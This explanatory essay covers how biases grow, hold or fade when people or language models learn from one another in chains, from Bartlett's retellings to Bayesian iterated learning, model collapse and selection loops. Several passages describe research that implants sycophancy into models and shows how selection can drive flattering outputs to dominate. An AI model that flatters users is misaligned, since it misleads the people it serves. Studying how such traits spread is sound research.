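# Bias amplification when language models learn from one another in chains

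## What a transmission chain is and how bias in it is measured

A transmission chain is a sequence in which each participant's output becomes the next participant's input, as in the party game of telephone, where players pass a message along a line by whispering. Psychologists have run such chains with people for over a century. More recently, researchers have run them with language models, which are programs that learn from large collections of text to produce text of their own. These models now routinely receive text from other models, as when one summarises an article that another drafted, or when developers train a new model on web pages that older models helped to write. If every model in a chain leans slightly towards gloomy or flattering text, the bias may build up along the chain, level off or fade. Experiments have produced all three outcomes, and differences in how the chains worked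 explain the apparent contradiction.

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett had a chain of people in Cambridge retell a Native American folk tale, *War of the Ghosts*, in which a young man joins a war party of ghosts, takes a wound he cannot feel, and dies the next morning. At the end of the original, the man falls down at sunrise, something black comes out of his mouth, and his face contorts. Wagoner (2015) reprints successive retellings of this ending in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*. The first kept the sunrise, the fall and the black thing, dropped the contorted face, and added a cry. In the second, the cry was gone and the man fell because he felt faint while trying to get up. In the third, he felt no pain until sunrise the next day, the fall was missing, and the black thing was "great" and "flew" out of his mouth.

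Each change is small, but the version the second person received did not mention the contorted face, so that person could not restore it. The same is true of every later loss. By the fourth version the black thing is the man's soul, by the sixth it is a spirit, and in the ninth the man dies with no mention of a soul or spirit. Wagoner reads the series as a movement towards a conventional form, in which a thing flying out of a mouth leads to the idea of a soul. This is plausible, but it is an after-the-fact interpretation of a single chain.

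### What chains were built to show about people

Bartlett called the method serial reproduction. A participant read a text twice and wrote it down from memory 15 to 30 minutes later, and the next participant then read that version. He ran his early experiments between 1913 and 1916 and published them in a book in 1932. In his chapter on the method, *Experiments on Remembering* (1995) in the modern edition, he describes the aim as studying how the changes made by many individuals combine, as when a rumour or a decorative design takes shape within a group. The starting text is the same for everyone, so any change that keeps going in one direction must come from the people.

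Some changes did continue in the same direction from one retelling to the next. Proper names rarely lasted more than a few retellings. Stories gained explanatory links, and often a moral, while argumentative passages lost their links and shrank to bare opinion. A drawing of an Egyptian owl hieroglyph ended up as a black cat. Bartlett also compared an English group with an Indian one and found that each changed the story in its own way, with more elaboration in the Indian group, so the starting material alone did not determine how a chain developed.

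Bartlett refused to use statistics and printed selected chains in full. Wagoner defends this choice, arguing that averages hide how a change unfolds, but also reports later psychologists' complaints, including Roediger's that Bartlett's book contains no true experiments. The complaint is serious for the study of bias, because a reader of a single chain cannot tell whether a change comes from a tendency that all the retellers share or from one person's slip that everyone afterwards inherited.

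Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, used chains that yield numerical data to study iterated learning, a transmission chain in which each learner infers a rule or habit from the previous learner's examples and then produces new ones. Participants learned an "alien" language of written labels for 27 pictures, which combined three shapes, three colours and three kinds of movement. The labels were initially random strings of syllables. Each participant studied the labels for about half the pictures and then labelled all 27, including those they had never seen named. Their answers became the next participant's language. Participants did not know they were learning from another participant's answers, and all were trying to copy the language they had been taught.

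In four chains of ten people, the 27 distinct labels fell to between two and five, but the languages also became more structured. In one chain, every object moving horizontally came to be called *tuge*, every spiralling object *poi*, and bouncing objects took different names according to shape. Someone who learns that system can label pictures they have never seen, and towards the end of some chains people reproduced the whole language without error. Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, attributes this to a bottleneck, in which each learner sees only part of the language, so arbitrary labels get lost and regular ones survive. In computer simulations that also began from random languages, a tighter bottleneck made structure appear faster, up to a limit.

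The only change in a second experiment was that, whenever a label stood for several pictures, Kirby and colleagues removed all but one of those label-picture pairs before training the next person. This is a selection step, meaning any filter, ranking or judge that decides which outputs reach the next generation. The participants could not have known about it, and their task was the same as before. Yet between 12 and 23 distinct labels survived to the tenth generation, and in the clearest case people built labels out of parts for colour, shape and movement. The outcome of a chain therefore depends on any selection between generations as well as on the learners.

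That complicates the common use of serial reproduction to estimate people's priors, that is, what a learner favours before seeing the data. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* that researchers use the method this way in areas such as visual memory and musical rhythm. The justification is a Bayesian theory in which chains drift towards the prior of their members.

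### How one language model learns from another

One route runs through the prompt, the text a model receives as its input. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, gave a model a human-written text with an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. They passed the result, with the same instruction, to a fresh instance of the model, and repeated this for 50 generations. As a formula:

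text at generation *i* + 1 = model(instruction, text at generation *i*)

The model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, never change. Each generation is the same model with no memory of the earlier ones, so only the text passes from one to the next. The prompt may also include examples from which the model has to infer a rule, which makes the chain one of iterated learning. A chain can also include both people and models. Li and colleagues passed stories through six stages of planning, writing and revision, and found that human contributors more often cut or reworked story elements, while AI agents tended to keep and elaborate on them.

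The other route is training, in which the developer adjusts a model's weights on text that its predecessor produced, usually by fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data). The effect persists across prompts and can appear in answers to questions the data didn't cover. Model collapse, the loss of variety and quality in models trained repeatedly on model-generated data, also occurs in training chains.

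Training chains differ in where each generation begins. In a restarted chain every generation begins from the same original model. In a continued chain it begins from its predecessor's weights. With M₀ for the original model, Mⱼ for the model at generation *j* and Dⱼ for the data its predecessor wrote:

- restarted: Mⱼ = train(M₀, Dⱼ)
- continued: Mⱼ = train(Mⱼ₋₁, Dⱼ)

In a restarted chain, a trait persists only if, in every generation, the old model expresses it in the sample of text it writes and training on that sample instils it in a model that never had it. In a continued chain, the trait is already in the weights, and each round of training strengthens or weakens it. Suppose one round can shift a score by at most 10 points and the original model scores 20. A restarted chain can then never pass 30, while a continued chain could reach 100 in eight rounds. Real training has no such fixed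 limit, and more data can move a model further, but the asymmetry remains.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, used both designs. Their ordinary fine-tuning runs restarted from the original model. For preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better, they ran continued chains and then restarted ones for comparison. This comparison is more informative than one between a restarted fine-tuning chain and a continued preference chain, which differ in both training method and starting model, either of which could cause a difference in results.

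### Putting a number on bias

Bias here means any measurable tendency, good or bad. Researchers choose a measure and use it to score each generation's output. Perez and colleagues used automatic measures of toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. Roe and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rate each answer from 1 to 100 for how strongly it showed a trait such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism.

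Amplification is then growth in the measured bias over the generations, maintenance is a roughly steady level, and decay is shrinkage. "Growth" needs a baseline and a margin. Roe and colleagues measured every generation against the seed model, the one in which they had first implanted the trait:

Δⱼ = s(Mⱼ) − s(M_seed)

where s is the trait score. A run counted as amplification if Δⱼ reached 15 points at any generation from the fourth onwards. They chose 15 to stay above the noise between runs. The rule is sensible but has edges. A trait that crept up by two points a generation would not qualify until the eighth, while one high reading is enough even if the score falls back afterwards.

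The choice of baseline matters in prompt chains too, because a model may change a text sharply at the first retelling and hardly at all after that. Every later generation would then look biased compared with the original, even though the bias had not accumulated across retellings. Perez and colleagues therefore compared later generations with the first, using a statistical test of whether two sets of values could plausibly come from the same distribution.

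An attractor is a value, or a kind of text, towards which chains move from different starting points. Perez and colleagues described it with two numbers. They fitted a straight line that predicts a chain's final value from its initial one:

final = I + s × initial

With an invented intercept of I = 30 and slope of s = 0.5, a chain that starts at 20 ends at 40. A second chain that starts at 40 ends at 50, a third ends at 55, and later chains approach 60. If the first chain starts at 100 instead, successive chains end at 80, 70 and 65, approaching the same value. This value, I / (1 − s), is the attractor's position, and the attractor's strength is 1 − |s|. At strength 1, every text ends at the same value after one chain, and at strength 0 there is no pull towards an attractor. The method assumes that one straight line fits all starting values. Such a line has only one attractor, so the method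 cannot describe chains that settle at two different values.

The example also shows that a single process can produce both amplification and decay. With the same learner and the same rule, the value rises in the chain that starts at 20 and falls in the chain that starts at 100. Two experiments that report opposite results may differ only in which side of an attractor they started on.

### Telling the patterns apart

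Here are three invented series for the number of negative words in a retelling. All start at 20.

| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement towards an attractor at 60 | 20 | 28 | 34 | 40 | 47 | 56 |
| Growth without limit | 20 | 25 | 31 | 39 | 61 | 186 |
| Random wandering | 20 | 27 | 33 | 39 | 29 | 23 |

In the top series, each generation closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 60. In the middle series, the count grows by a quarter each generation. In the bottom series, a coin toss decides whether the count goes up or down. After three generations all three counts have roughly doubled, and a researcher who stopped there would report amplification in every case. Yet chance alone produces three rises in a row in one out of eight coin-toss chains.

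Longer chains help distinguish runaway growth from convergence on an attractor, but not always. If the score cannot exceed 100, runaway growth levels off near 100 and looks like convergence.

Running chains from several starting points distinguishes the first two patterns. From a start of 90, the chain with an attractor at 60 falls to 84, 79 and 75, while the runaway chain climbs to 113, 141 and 176. Perez and colleagues picked 20 initial texts to cover the range of each property, and repeated the experiments with 100. They also estimated attractors from the first ten generations alone and compared them by eye with where the chains were after fifty. This is a better test than fitting a curve to the whole series, because the prediction could have turned out wrong.

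Running a chain repeatedly from the same starting point helps distinguish random movement from a real tendency. Language models choose their words partly by chance, so two runs with identical settings come out differently. Over many runs, chains that move at random scatter around 20, whereas chains with a real tendency move in the same direction. Perez and colleagues ran each text five times for each model and instruction. Roe and colleagues reran four cases of amplification they had found, using new random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance element. They did this once with the same seed model and once with a retrained one, which separates the role of chance in implanting the trait from its role in passing the trait on.

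Neither control shows that the bias under study caused the movement. To test that, the researcher needs a second chain with the same model, prompts and number of generations, but with starting data that lacks the trait. If the score rises there too, the cause is repeated training on model-made text or how the judge scores text. As a partial substitute, Kirby and colleagues shuffled each language's labels among the pictures 1,000 times and checked whether the real arrangement was more orderly than the shuffled ones. This rules out chance order in a given language but does not show what a chain of unbiased learners would have produced. Roe and colleagues plot the original model's score as a flat reference line in their preference-training results. The line shows how far a trained model has moved from its origin, but not how far the same rounds of training would have moved a model with no implanted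 trait.

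## Why repeated learning pulls a chain towards the learner's prior

Suppose each learner in a chain has to work out whether the previous learner writes in a formal or a casual style. A formal writer produces formal-looking texts 80% of the time and casual-looking texts 20% of the time, and a casual writer does the reverse. Before reading anything, every learner assigns a probability of 0.6 to the previous learner being a formal writer. Each learner then reads one or two texts, settles on a style and writes in it for the next learner. What share of learners far down the chain will write formally?

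The answer can be 60%, 50% or 90%, depending on how learners turn evidence into a decision and how much they read. The theory behind these figures comes from research on how languages evolve. It is the main theoretical reason to expect small biases to grow in chains of language models.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability a learner should assign to a hypothesis *h* (here, a style) after seeing data *d*:

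P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

P(h) is the prior. P(d | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. P(d) is the probability of the data averaged over all hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the results add up to 1. The left-hand side is the posterior, the learner's belief after seeing the data.

When a learner reads one formal-looking text, multiplying likelihood by prior gives the formal hypothesis a score of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and the casual one 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The posterior for formality is therefore 0.48 / 0.56, or 0.857. After a casual-looking text, the scores are 0.12 and 0.32, and the posterior for formality is 0.273. This is higher than the posterior for casualness after a formal-looking text, which is only 0.143, so formality remains more probable after contrary evidence than casualness does.

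In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) suggest thinking of the prior as the amount of evidence a learner needs before adopting a hypothesis. The prior covers everything that makes one hypothesis easier to learn than another, including limited memory and experience in other areas, so it need not be inborn or a conscious belief. In a language model, it would include whatever the model absorbed from its training text before the chain began.

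### Learners who sample end up at their prior

The learner needs a rule for choosing a style from its posterior. It could choose at random in proportion to the posterior, so that about 857 of 1,000 learners who have each read one formal-looking text write formally. People often do roughly this in learning experiments, and psychologists call it probability matching.

Two numbers then describe the whole chain. The chance that a formal writer's successor also writes formally is

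0.8 × 0.857 + 0.2 × 0.273 = 0.74

and the chance that a casual writer's successor writes formally is

0.2 × 0.857 + 0.8 × 0.273 = 0.39

If the first writer is casual, the probability of a formal writer is 39% in the next generation, then rises to 53%, 57% and 59%. If the first writer is formal, the probability is 74% in the next generation, then falls to 65%, 62% and 61%. Both sequences approach the prior of 60%.

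Griffiths and Kalish proved that this holds for any set of hypotheses and any amount of data. The core of the proof is short. Suppose that at some generation the hypotheses already occur with their prior probabilities. The data which that generation produces then have exactly the probabilities P(d) in Bayes' rule. The probability that the next learner adopts hypothesis *h* is the sum, over all possible data, of the chance of seeing the data times the chance of choosing *h* after seeing them:

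Σ P(h | d) × P(d) = Σ P(d | h) × P(h) = P(h) × Σ P(d | h) = P(h)

The first step is Bayes' rule with both sides multiplied by P(d). The last step holds because the probabilities of all the data a given hypothesis could produce add up to 1. A chain that has reached the prior therefore stays there.

The chain converges to the learner's prior from any starting point, which follows from standard results on processes in which each state depends only on the one before. Intuitively, the original data enter the chain once, while the prior acts in every generation. In the example, each generation leaves 35% of the remaining distance to 60%. If learners read two texts instead of one, 52% remains, so the chain still approaches 60%, but more slowly.

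The proof assumes that all learners share a prior and know how reliable the texts are, and that the chain can in principle move from any hypothesis to any other. The last assumption would fail if texts always revealed the writer's style perfectly, because the chain would then keep the first writer's style forever.

For samplers, repetition does not exaggerate the prior. If the learners' prior favors formal writing 60 to 40, the chain settles at that same ratio. When the first writer is casual, formality rises from nothing over later generations because the learners already had that preference, though an observer might mistake the rise for amplification.

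### Learners who choose the most probable hypothesis

A learner can instead always adopt the hypothesis with the highest posterior, which gives it the best chance of matching the previous learner. After one text, this learner adopts whichever style the text appears to have, because the two possible posteriors, 0.857 and 0.273, fall on either side of one half. The prior is too weak to outweigh even one text. Each style therefore passes to the next generation 80% of the time, so the long-run share of formal writers is 50%.

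With two texts the outcome changes. Two formal-looking texts produce a formal writer and two casual-looking texts a casual one, but when the texts disagree they cancel out and the prior decides in favour of formality. A formal writer has a casual successor only if both texts mislead, with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. A casual writer has a formal successor unless both texts look casual, so with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. In the long run switches in the two directions must balance, which gives

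share of formal writers = 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.04) = 0.9

| Learner | Formal to formal | Formal to casual | Casual to formal | Casual to casual | Long-run share formal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples, one text | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.6 |
| Samples, two texts | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.6 |
| Chooses most probable, one text | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| Chooses most probable, two texts | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.9 |

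The jump from 50% to 90% has little to do with two texts being more than one. With three texts there are no ties, the majority wins, and the share is 50% again. With four it is 87%. The prior gets its chance when the evidence is ambiguous. Griffiths and Kalish's formula for two hypotheses makes this explicit. Let *s* be the probability that the data fit both hypotheses equally well, and ε the probability that data which do discriminate point the wrong way. As long as the prior is too weak to overrule discriminating data, the long-run share of the favoured hypothesis is

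[s + (1 − s)ε] / [s + 2(1 − s)ε]

With one text, *s* is 0 and the formula gives 0.5. With two, the texts disagree in 32% of cases and mislead in 4%, so the formula gives 0.36 / 0.40, or 0.9.

The prior does not appear in the formula. With two texts, any prior for formality above 0.5 and below about 0.94 leads to the same 90%, so learners with a barely detectable lean produce the same chains as learners with a strong one. Choosing the most probable hypothesis can also understate a prior. Learners who favour formality at 0.75 and read one text, for example, still end up at 50%.

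Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths worked out a larger case in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*. Their languages assign each of four meanings to one of four classes, which makes 256 possible languages. In four of these, all the meanings share a class, so the language is fully regular. The learners had a weak preference for regularity, which gave these four languages a combined prior of about 2.3%. When each learner saw ten examples and chose the most probable language, the fully regular languages made up 58% of languages in the long run. That share rose to 70% with six examples and 84% with three. The less data each generation passed on, the more often the learners' weak preference decided the outcome.

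Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007) concluded in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* that cultural transmission can turn weak biases into strong universals, features that all or nearly all languages share. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language*, a later paper, adds that the strength of learners' bias may be unrelated to how strongly it shows in the resulting languages. This undermines the practice of inferring people's priors from the end of a chain. The inference is sound if people sample hypotheses in proportion to their probability, but if they choose the most probable one, the end of the chain may show which option they favour and almost nothing about how strongly they favour it.

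### Applying the theory to language models

In 2024, Ren, Guo and colleagues, in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, carried this theory over to language models. They divide each generation into three phases:

1. Imitation. A new agent with prior P₀ learns from examples that its predecessor produced.
2. Interaction. The agent uses what it has learned on some task, and the results rule out hypotheses that don't work. In the idealised version only a set of effective hypotheses, H_eff, survives.
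3. Transmission. The agent picks the most probable hypothesis that remains and produces examples from it for the next generation.

The interaction phase is a selection step in mathematical form.

According to their Proposition 1, if agents share a prior and go through enough generations, all the probability ends up on a single hypothesis, a stationary point of the prior within H_eff. This is usually a local peak, meaning that no slightly different hypothesis is more probable under the prior. For the two writing styles, the proposition predicts 100% formal writers. If the interaction phase excluded formality, it would predict 100% casual writers, because filtering out hypotheses has the same effect in the proof as setting their prior to zero.

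Ren and colleagues illustrate this with simulated Bayesian agents who name four objects (a blue circle, a blue box, a red circle and a red box) with two-digit codes. The prior favours naming systems with a short description, and the system with the shortest gives every object the same name. In a chain with imitation alone, this system takes over, although it is useless for telling the objects apart. When agents also play a communication game and learn only from the successful rounds, systems with one digit for colour and one for shape take over, whichever kind of system the chain started with. The simulation supports the claim about filtering better than the claim about full convergence, because Ren and colleagues put the prior probability of the one-name system at about 0.6, so it would also dominate a chain that only reproduced the prior.

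Proposition 2 covers a model that reads examples in its prompt, written by another model with the same prior, and then produces new ones. According to the proposition, this is equivalent to choosing the most probable hypothesis given the examples and then writing from it. If that is right, Proposition 1 also applies to prompt chains. Ren and colleagues tested this prediction with several commercial models.

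The proof of Proposition 2 requires a large number of examples. As the number grows, the likelihood of the hypothesis that generated them outgrows that of every other hypothesis, and almost all of the posterior probability concentrates on it. Sampling from the posterior then gives almost the same result as choosing the most probable hypothesis. But a learner that reliably identifies its predecessor's hypothesis also copies it, so the prior has almost no effect. The condition that makes a model behave as if it chose the most probable hypothesis is therefore close to the condition under which the hypothesis stops changing along the chain.

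The equivalence fails when there are few examples. After reading one formal-looking text, an ideal predictor makes the next one formal-looking with probability 0.71, because it allows for the chance that it misjudged the style. A most-probable chooser does so with probability 0.8. Griffiths and Kalish showed that a chain of ideal predictors behaves like a chain of samplers. It settles at the mix of texts that the prior implies, here 56% formal-looking, without exaggerating the prior's bias.

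### Why the example stops at 90%

Under Proposition 1, convergence is complete, but when each learner sees two texts and chooses the most probable hypothesis, the share of formal writers levels off at 90%. It stays below 100% because, in every generation, an average of one formal writer in 25 produces two misleading texts by chance and has a casual successor.

The proof removes this element by assuming that each generation passes on enough data to stand in for everything the predecessor might have written. Each hypothesis then gets a score, and the learner adopts the highest:

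average log-likelihood of the predecessor's output + (1/m) × log P₀(h)

where *m* is the number of examples. For the two styles this does not give 100% formality either. If the predecessor is casual, the casual hypothesis leads by 0.83 on the first term (using natural logarithms), and the prior gives the formal one an advantage of 0.41/m, which is smaller for every *m*. A casual writer would have casual successors for ever. Without chance errors the chain freezes at its starting point. Griffiths and Kalish had already noted that the statistical algorithm behind this proof, expectation-maximisation, can settle on an inferior answer when the hypotheses are separate alternatives.

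The argument works better when hypotheses form a continuous range. Let formality be a dial from 0 to 100, with a bell-shaped prior centred on 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A writer's texts scatter around the writer's own setting with a standard deviation of 20. A learner who reads *m* texts and picks the most probable setting adopts

new setting = w × average of the texts + (1 − w) × 50, where w = m / (m + 4)

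The 4 is the ratio of the two variances, 400 to 100. With four texts, *w* is one half, so each generation moves half the remaining distance to 50. If the average of the texts always equalled the writer's true setting, every chain would converge on exactly 50, as Proposition 1 predicts. A neighbouring setting fits the data almost as well as the true one, so the prior can outweigh the data at each small step. It could not do so when the only alternative was a complete change of style.

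With chance variation included again, the chain never settles on a single value. With four texts per generation, the settings end up scattered around 50 with a standard deviation of 5.8. The standard deviation is 6.7 with 16 texts and approaches 7.1 as the sample grows. More data reduce the noise in each generation but weaken the prior's pull by about as much. The final spread is narrower than the prior's standard deviation of 10, so the chain does concentrate around what learners favour.

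This agrees with Griffiths and Kalish's conclusion, from the same algorithm, that hypotheses gather around the peak of the prior and keep some variance. The favourite hypothesis doesn't necessarily dominate just because the *average* hypothesis sits at the peak, although Ren and colleagues infer that it does when they cite this kind of result for the case of a single example per generation.

With two separate hypotheses, a chain can also reach 100% because the models learn nothing from it. If texts matched their writer's style only 55% of the time, a single text could never outweigh a prior of 0.6 for the formal style, so every learner would adopt that style whatever its predecessor did.

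### Whether trained networks fit the assumptions

The shared prior is the easiest assumption to meet, and a restarted chain meets it by construction. Ren and colleagues say it is enough for the models to share a tendency towards the bias, which is a weaker condition.

It is less clear that training amounts to choosing the most probable hypothesis. Griffiths and Kalish note that researchers can interpret gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that trains a neural network, as doing this. But the prior in that interpretation applies to the network's weights, and it does not translate simply into a preference for formal prose. Ren and colleagues concede that developers usually stop training before the model has fully learned its data, which violates the strict Bayesian assumption, but they argue that every fine-tuning method makes the predecessor's outputs more probable, as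 Bayesian learning would.

The reply establishes that a student moves towards its teacher, but not that it overshoots in the direction of its own preference, which amplification requires. Ordinary training on text rewards a network for matching frequencies. If 56% of the training texts look formal, the network scores best by writing formal-looking texts 56% of the time. It can do this without deciding that the teacher is "a formal writer" and acting accordingly. Such a network is estimating a proportion, which is closer to the dial than to the choice between two styles.

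*Neutral Evolution* (Blythe, 2011) describes an analysis of Bayesian learners who infer how often their teacher uses each of several variants and adopt the average of their posterior. When learners hear many examples, the chain behaves like random copying with a constant rate of mutation, and the prior sets that rate. Such a chain changes at random as well as moving towards the prior, and the favoured variant is not guaranteed to take over. The theory therefore gives more reason to expect that chains of trained models will move towards what the original model favours than that this preference will become absolute.

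### A trait that only the teacher has

If a researcher trains a trait into the first model and then runs a restarted chain, that model is like a casual first writer followed by learners who lean towards formality. Among samplers who read one text, the probability of a casual writer falls from 100% to 61%, 47% and 43%, and settles at 40%. Among most-probable choosers who read two, it falls to 64%, 42% and 29% on the way to 10%. The trait fades to a level that no longer depends on the first model, while the original model's existing leanings grow over the generations.

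Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, compare the process to passing Quenya, one of Tolkien's invented languages, down a line of English speakers. After enough generations, the speakers would be teaching each other English. Chazelle and Wang also found that the original language can survive indefinitely, with a probability as close to 1 as desired, if there are finitely many possible languages and the amount of data each learner gets grows in proportion to the logarithm of the generation number.

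A trait also fades more slowly when each generation learns from more data, and fine-tuning usually uses a lot. On the dial, a chain with four texts per generation loses half its distance from the prior in one step. With 400 texts, it takes about 70 generations to lose half, and more than 90% of the original distance remains after ten. Researchers who ran only ten generations would report that the trait held steady, and their result would be compatible with a theory in which it eventually disappears.

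Growth in an implanted trait is more informative. If the trait becomes stronger than it was in the first model, the explanation has to be a bias towards it in the original model, a selection step, or something in the training method that the Bayesian account leaves out. The first explanation is too easy to claim afterwards, because any growth can be attributed to a hidden prior. Checking how often the original model shows the trait is not enough, because the prior concerns how readily a model learns a trait, and a model may quickly learn one it rarely shows. A fairer test would be to measure in advance how many examples it takes to instil the trait and how many to instil its opposite.

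In a continued chain the prediction changes. For example, a model might give formality a probability of 0.6, sample a style, write one text and then update on that text. With probability 0.56 the text looks formal and the model's probability for formality rises to 0.857; otherwise it falls to 0.273. On average it stays at 0.6. But each update starts from the result of the last one, and over many rounds each chain approaches certainty, with 60% of chains ending up formal and 40% casual. If the model instead always writes in whichever style it currently thinks more probable, 80% end up formal. No outside prior pulls an implanted trait back in such a chain, because the trait is now part of the model's starting state in each round.

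## How lost variety, fresh data and selection change the outcome

A chain's output can change over generations even if its learners have no preferences pulling it towards a prior. Each generation passes on a limited amount of data, so some variety is lost by chance. Selection can also change the data that the next generation learns from.

### Losing rare items by chance

Suppose a generation writes N words, drawing each one independently, and a certain word has frequency p. The probability that the word never appears is

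(1 − p)^N

A word with probability p = 0.001 has a 0.999^1000, or about 37%, chance of never appearing in a text of N = 1,000 words, although on average it would appear once. With 10,000 words, the chance falls below 0.01%. If the next model learns only from a text without the word and gives unseen words a probability of zero, the word is lost permanently. If the word appears three times in 1,000 words, the next model learns a frequency of 0.003, and nothing corrects it back to 0.001.

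Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, measured this loss with a model that predicts each word from the two before it, based on counts of which words followed that pair in a text. He fitted it to Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, which contains about four million words, 55,000 of them distinct, then repeatedly generated a new text and refitted the model to it. After 12 generations, 47% of Doyle's distinct words remained, compared with 45% of Jane Austen's and 41% of Charles Darwin's. Only 21% of Doyle's three-word sequences survived, because a sequence survives only if all its words recur together in the same order. When a sequence is missing, the model uses a shorter context, and its text stays fluent but becomes more generic.

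*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) attributes model collapse to three sources of error: sampling loss, models that cannot represent the true distribution, and training that fails to find the best fit. Better models and training would reduce the last two, but a finite sample would still miss rare items.

### Collapse without bias amplification

According to Xie and Hu, a chain trained only on its own output ends with all the probability on a single outcome, and the chance that a given outcome is the one that remains equals its original probability. If 30% of the original model's stories are gloomy and the rest cheerful, 30% of such chains end up entirely gloomy and 70% entirely cheerful. Averaged over many chains, the share of gloomy stories stays at 30%.

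Bias amplification shifts the average output. Detecting this shift takes repeated runs, whereas collapse is visible in the range of a single chain's output.

A category can also keep its share of the output while its contents change. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained image models on small pictures of clothes and accessories, mixing fresh real pictures with randomly altered output from the previous model. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Other items had changed enough to be classified as bags while typical bags had become less typical, so counting bags alone would not have revealed the loss.

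When a model always outputs its most probable answer, its outputs become both more biased and less varied. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) imagine photographs of female health workers, two-thirds labelled as nurses and one-third as doctors, with nothing in the pictures to distinguish the two jobs. A model that assigns labels at random in those proportions keeps the share of nurses at two-thirds, but one that always chooses the more likely label labels every new picture "nurse", and the next model learns from those labels.

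In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found at least four uses of the term "model collapse": error that grows without limit, output that shrinks to one or a few types, output that becomes uniform, and amplification of artefacts that earlier models introduced. The fourth is close to bias amplification, so a proof that error does not grow without limit may not apply to bias amplification.

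### Selection multiplies the odds

Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are flattering and a selection step keeps flattering outputs twice as readily as the rest. The next model reproduces the selected mixture exactly. The odds of flattery start at 1 to 9 and double in every generation:

| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of a flattering output | 1:9 | 2:9 | 4:9 | 8:9 | 16:9 | 32:9 |
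| Share | 10% | 18% | 31% | 47% | 64% | 78% |

After ten generations, the share of flattering outputs is 99%, even though no model in the chain has its own bias towards flattery and each copies its data faithfully. Weaker selection produces the same result more slowly. If the selection step is only 10% more likely to keep a flattering output than a non-flattering one, the share takes about 36 generations to reach 78%.

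Selection of this kind already happens. Users of the image generator Midjourney see four candidates for each prompt and choose one to enlarge, and a dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged images. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analysed such loops in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In their model a user sees K candidates and picks each with a probability proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) is the reward, a number for how much the user likes output x. With very many candidates, one generation changes an output's share as follows:

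new share of x = old share of x × e^r(x) / average of e^r over all outputs

In the flattery example, e^r is 2 for flattering outputs and 1 for the rest. Fewer candidates weaken the effect. If the user chooses between only two, flattery reaches 34% after five generations instead of 78%.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that a chain trained only on selected output converges on the first model's highest-reward outputs, and that reward rises more in each generation when it varies more between outputs. They also found that, with very many candidates to select from, *t* rounds of selection and retraining give the same result as one run of reinforcement learning from human feedback with its penalty set to 1/*t*. That standard method trains a model to score well on human preferences, while the penalty keeps it close to its starting point. Ordinary training on selected data therefore moves a model towards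 higher reward even if nobody trains it to do so directly.

### Drift and selection in a shared body of text

Riis puts both forces into one model of public text. The first, which he calls drift, is the random change in frequencies that causes sampling loss. A body of text has M word positions, and a rare form fills k of them. In each generation a fraction α of the positions, chosen at random, receives new words drawn from the current frequencies, and the rest stay as they are. The expected count afterwards is

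(1 − α)k + αk = k

so the rare form has no tendency to rise or fall. But its count keeps fluctuating until it reaches 0 or M, where it stays. Since the average must still be k at the end, the probability of taking over the whole text is k/M, and the probability of extinction is 1 − k/M. The replaced fraction α does not appear in either result. It sets how quickly the form reaches its end, but not how likely each end is.

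The claim holds for any α above zero as long as no new human text arrives and nobody prefers one form to another. It has practical consequences for rare words within a few generations, but common words take far longer. Under the standard approximation for this process, a form that fills half of a text as long as Doyle's would need more than five million generations to take over the text or disappear, even under full replacement. Over any realistic period, the speed of change matters more than the final outcome. When Riis replaced a quarter of the Doyle text in each generation, 86% of the distinct words remained after 12 generations, compared with 47% under full replacement.

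To study selection, he considers generators that see only a short context but can look a few words ahead and favour words that lead to acceptable continuations. If they publish everything they generate, the public text settles into a state where short-range statistics predict everything and looking ahead no longer helps. If publication favours structure that no short-context generator can produce, that structure persists. This second result applies to gradual scoring rules and may fail for strict cut-offs.

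Selection can therefore preserve variety that drift would destroy, although the surviving text may still be biased. A filter can test whether code or a mathematical answer is correct, but Riis notes that in open-ended prose it may reinforce existing social or editorial preferences. He does not claim that modern language models behave like his word-counting models. He argues that his models are relevant because any model trained to predict the next word moves towards the frequencies in the public text, however those arose.

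### When a model's owner and the public both select

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, extend Ferbach and colleagues' selection rule to two parties. The Owner, standing for the developer, chooses what the model learns from. The Public chooses which of the model's outputs to share and keep. With p_t for the distribution of outputs at generation *t*, the cycle is:

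1. The Owner selects: p̃_t(x) = p_t(x) × H_O(x)
2. The model learns the result: p_{t+1}(x) ≈ p̃_t(x)
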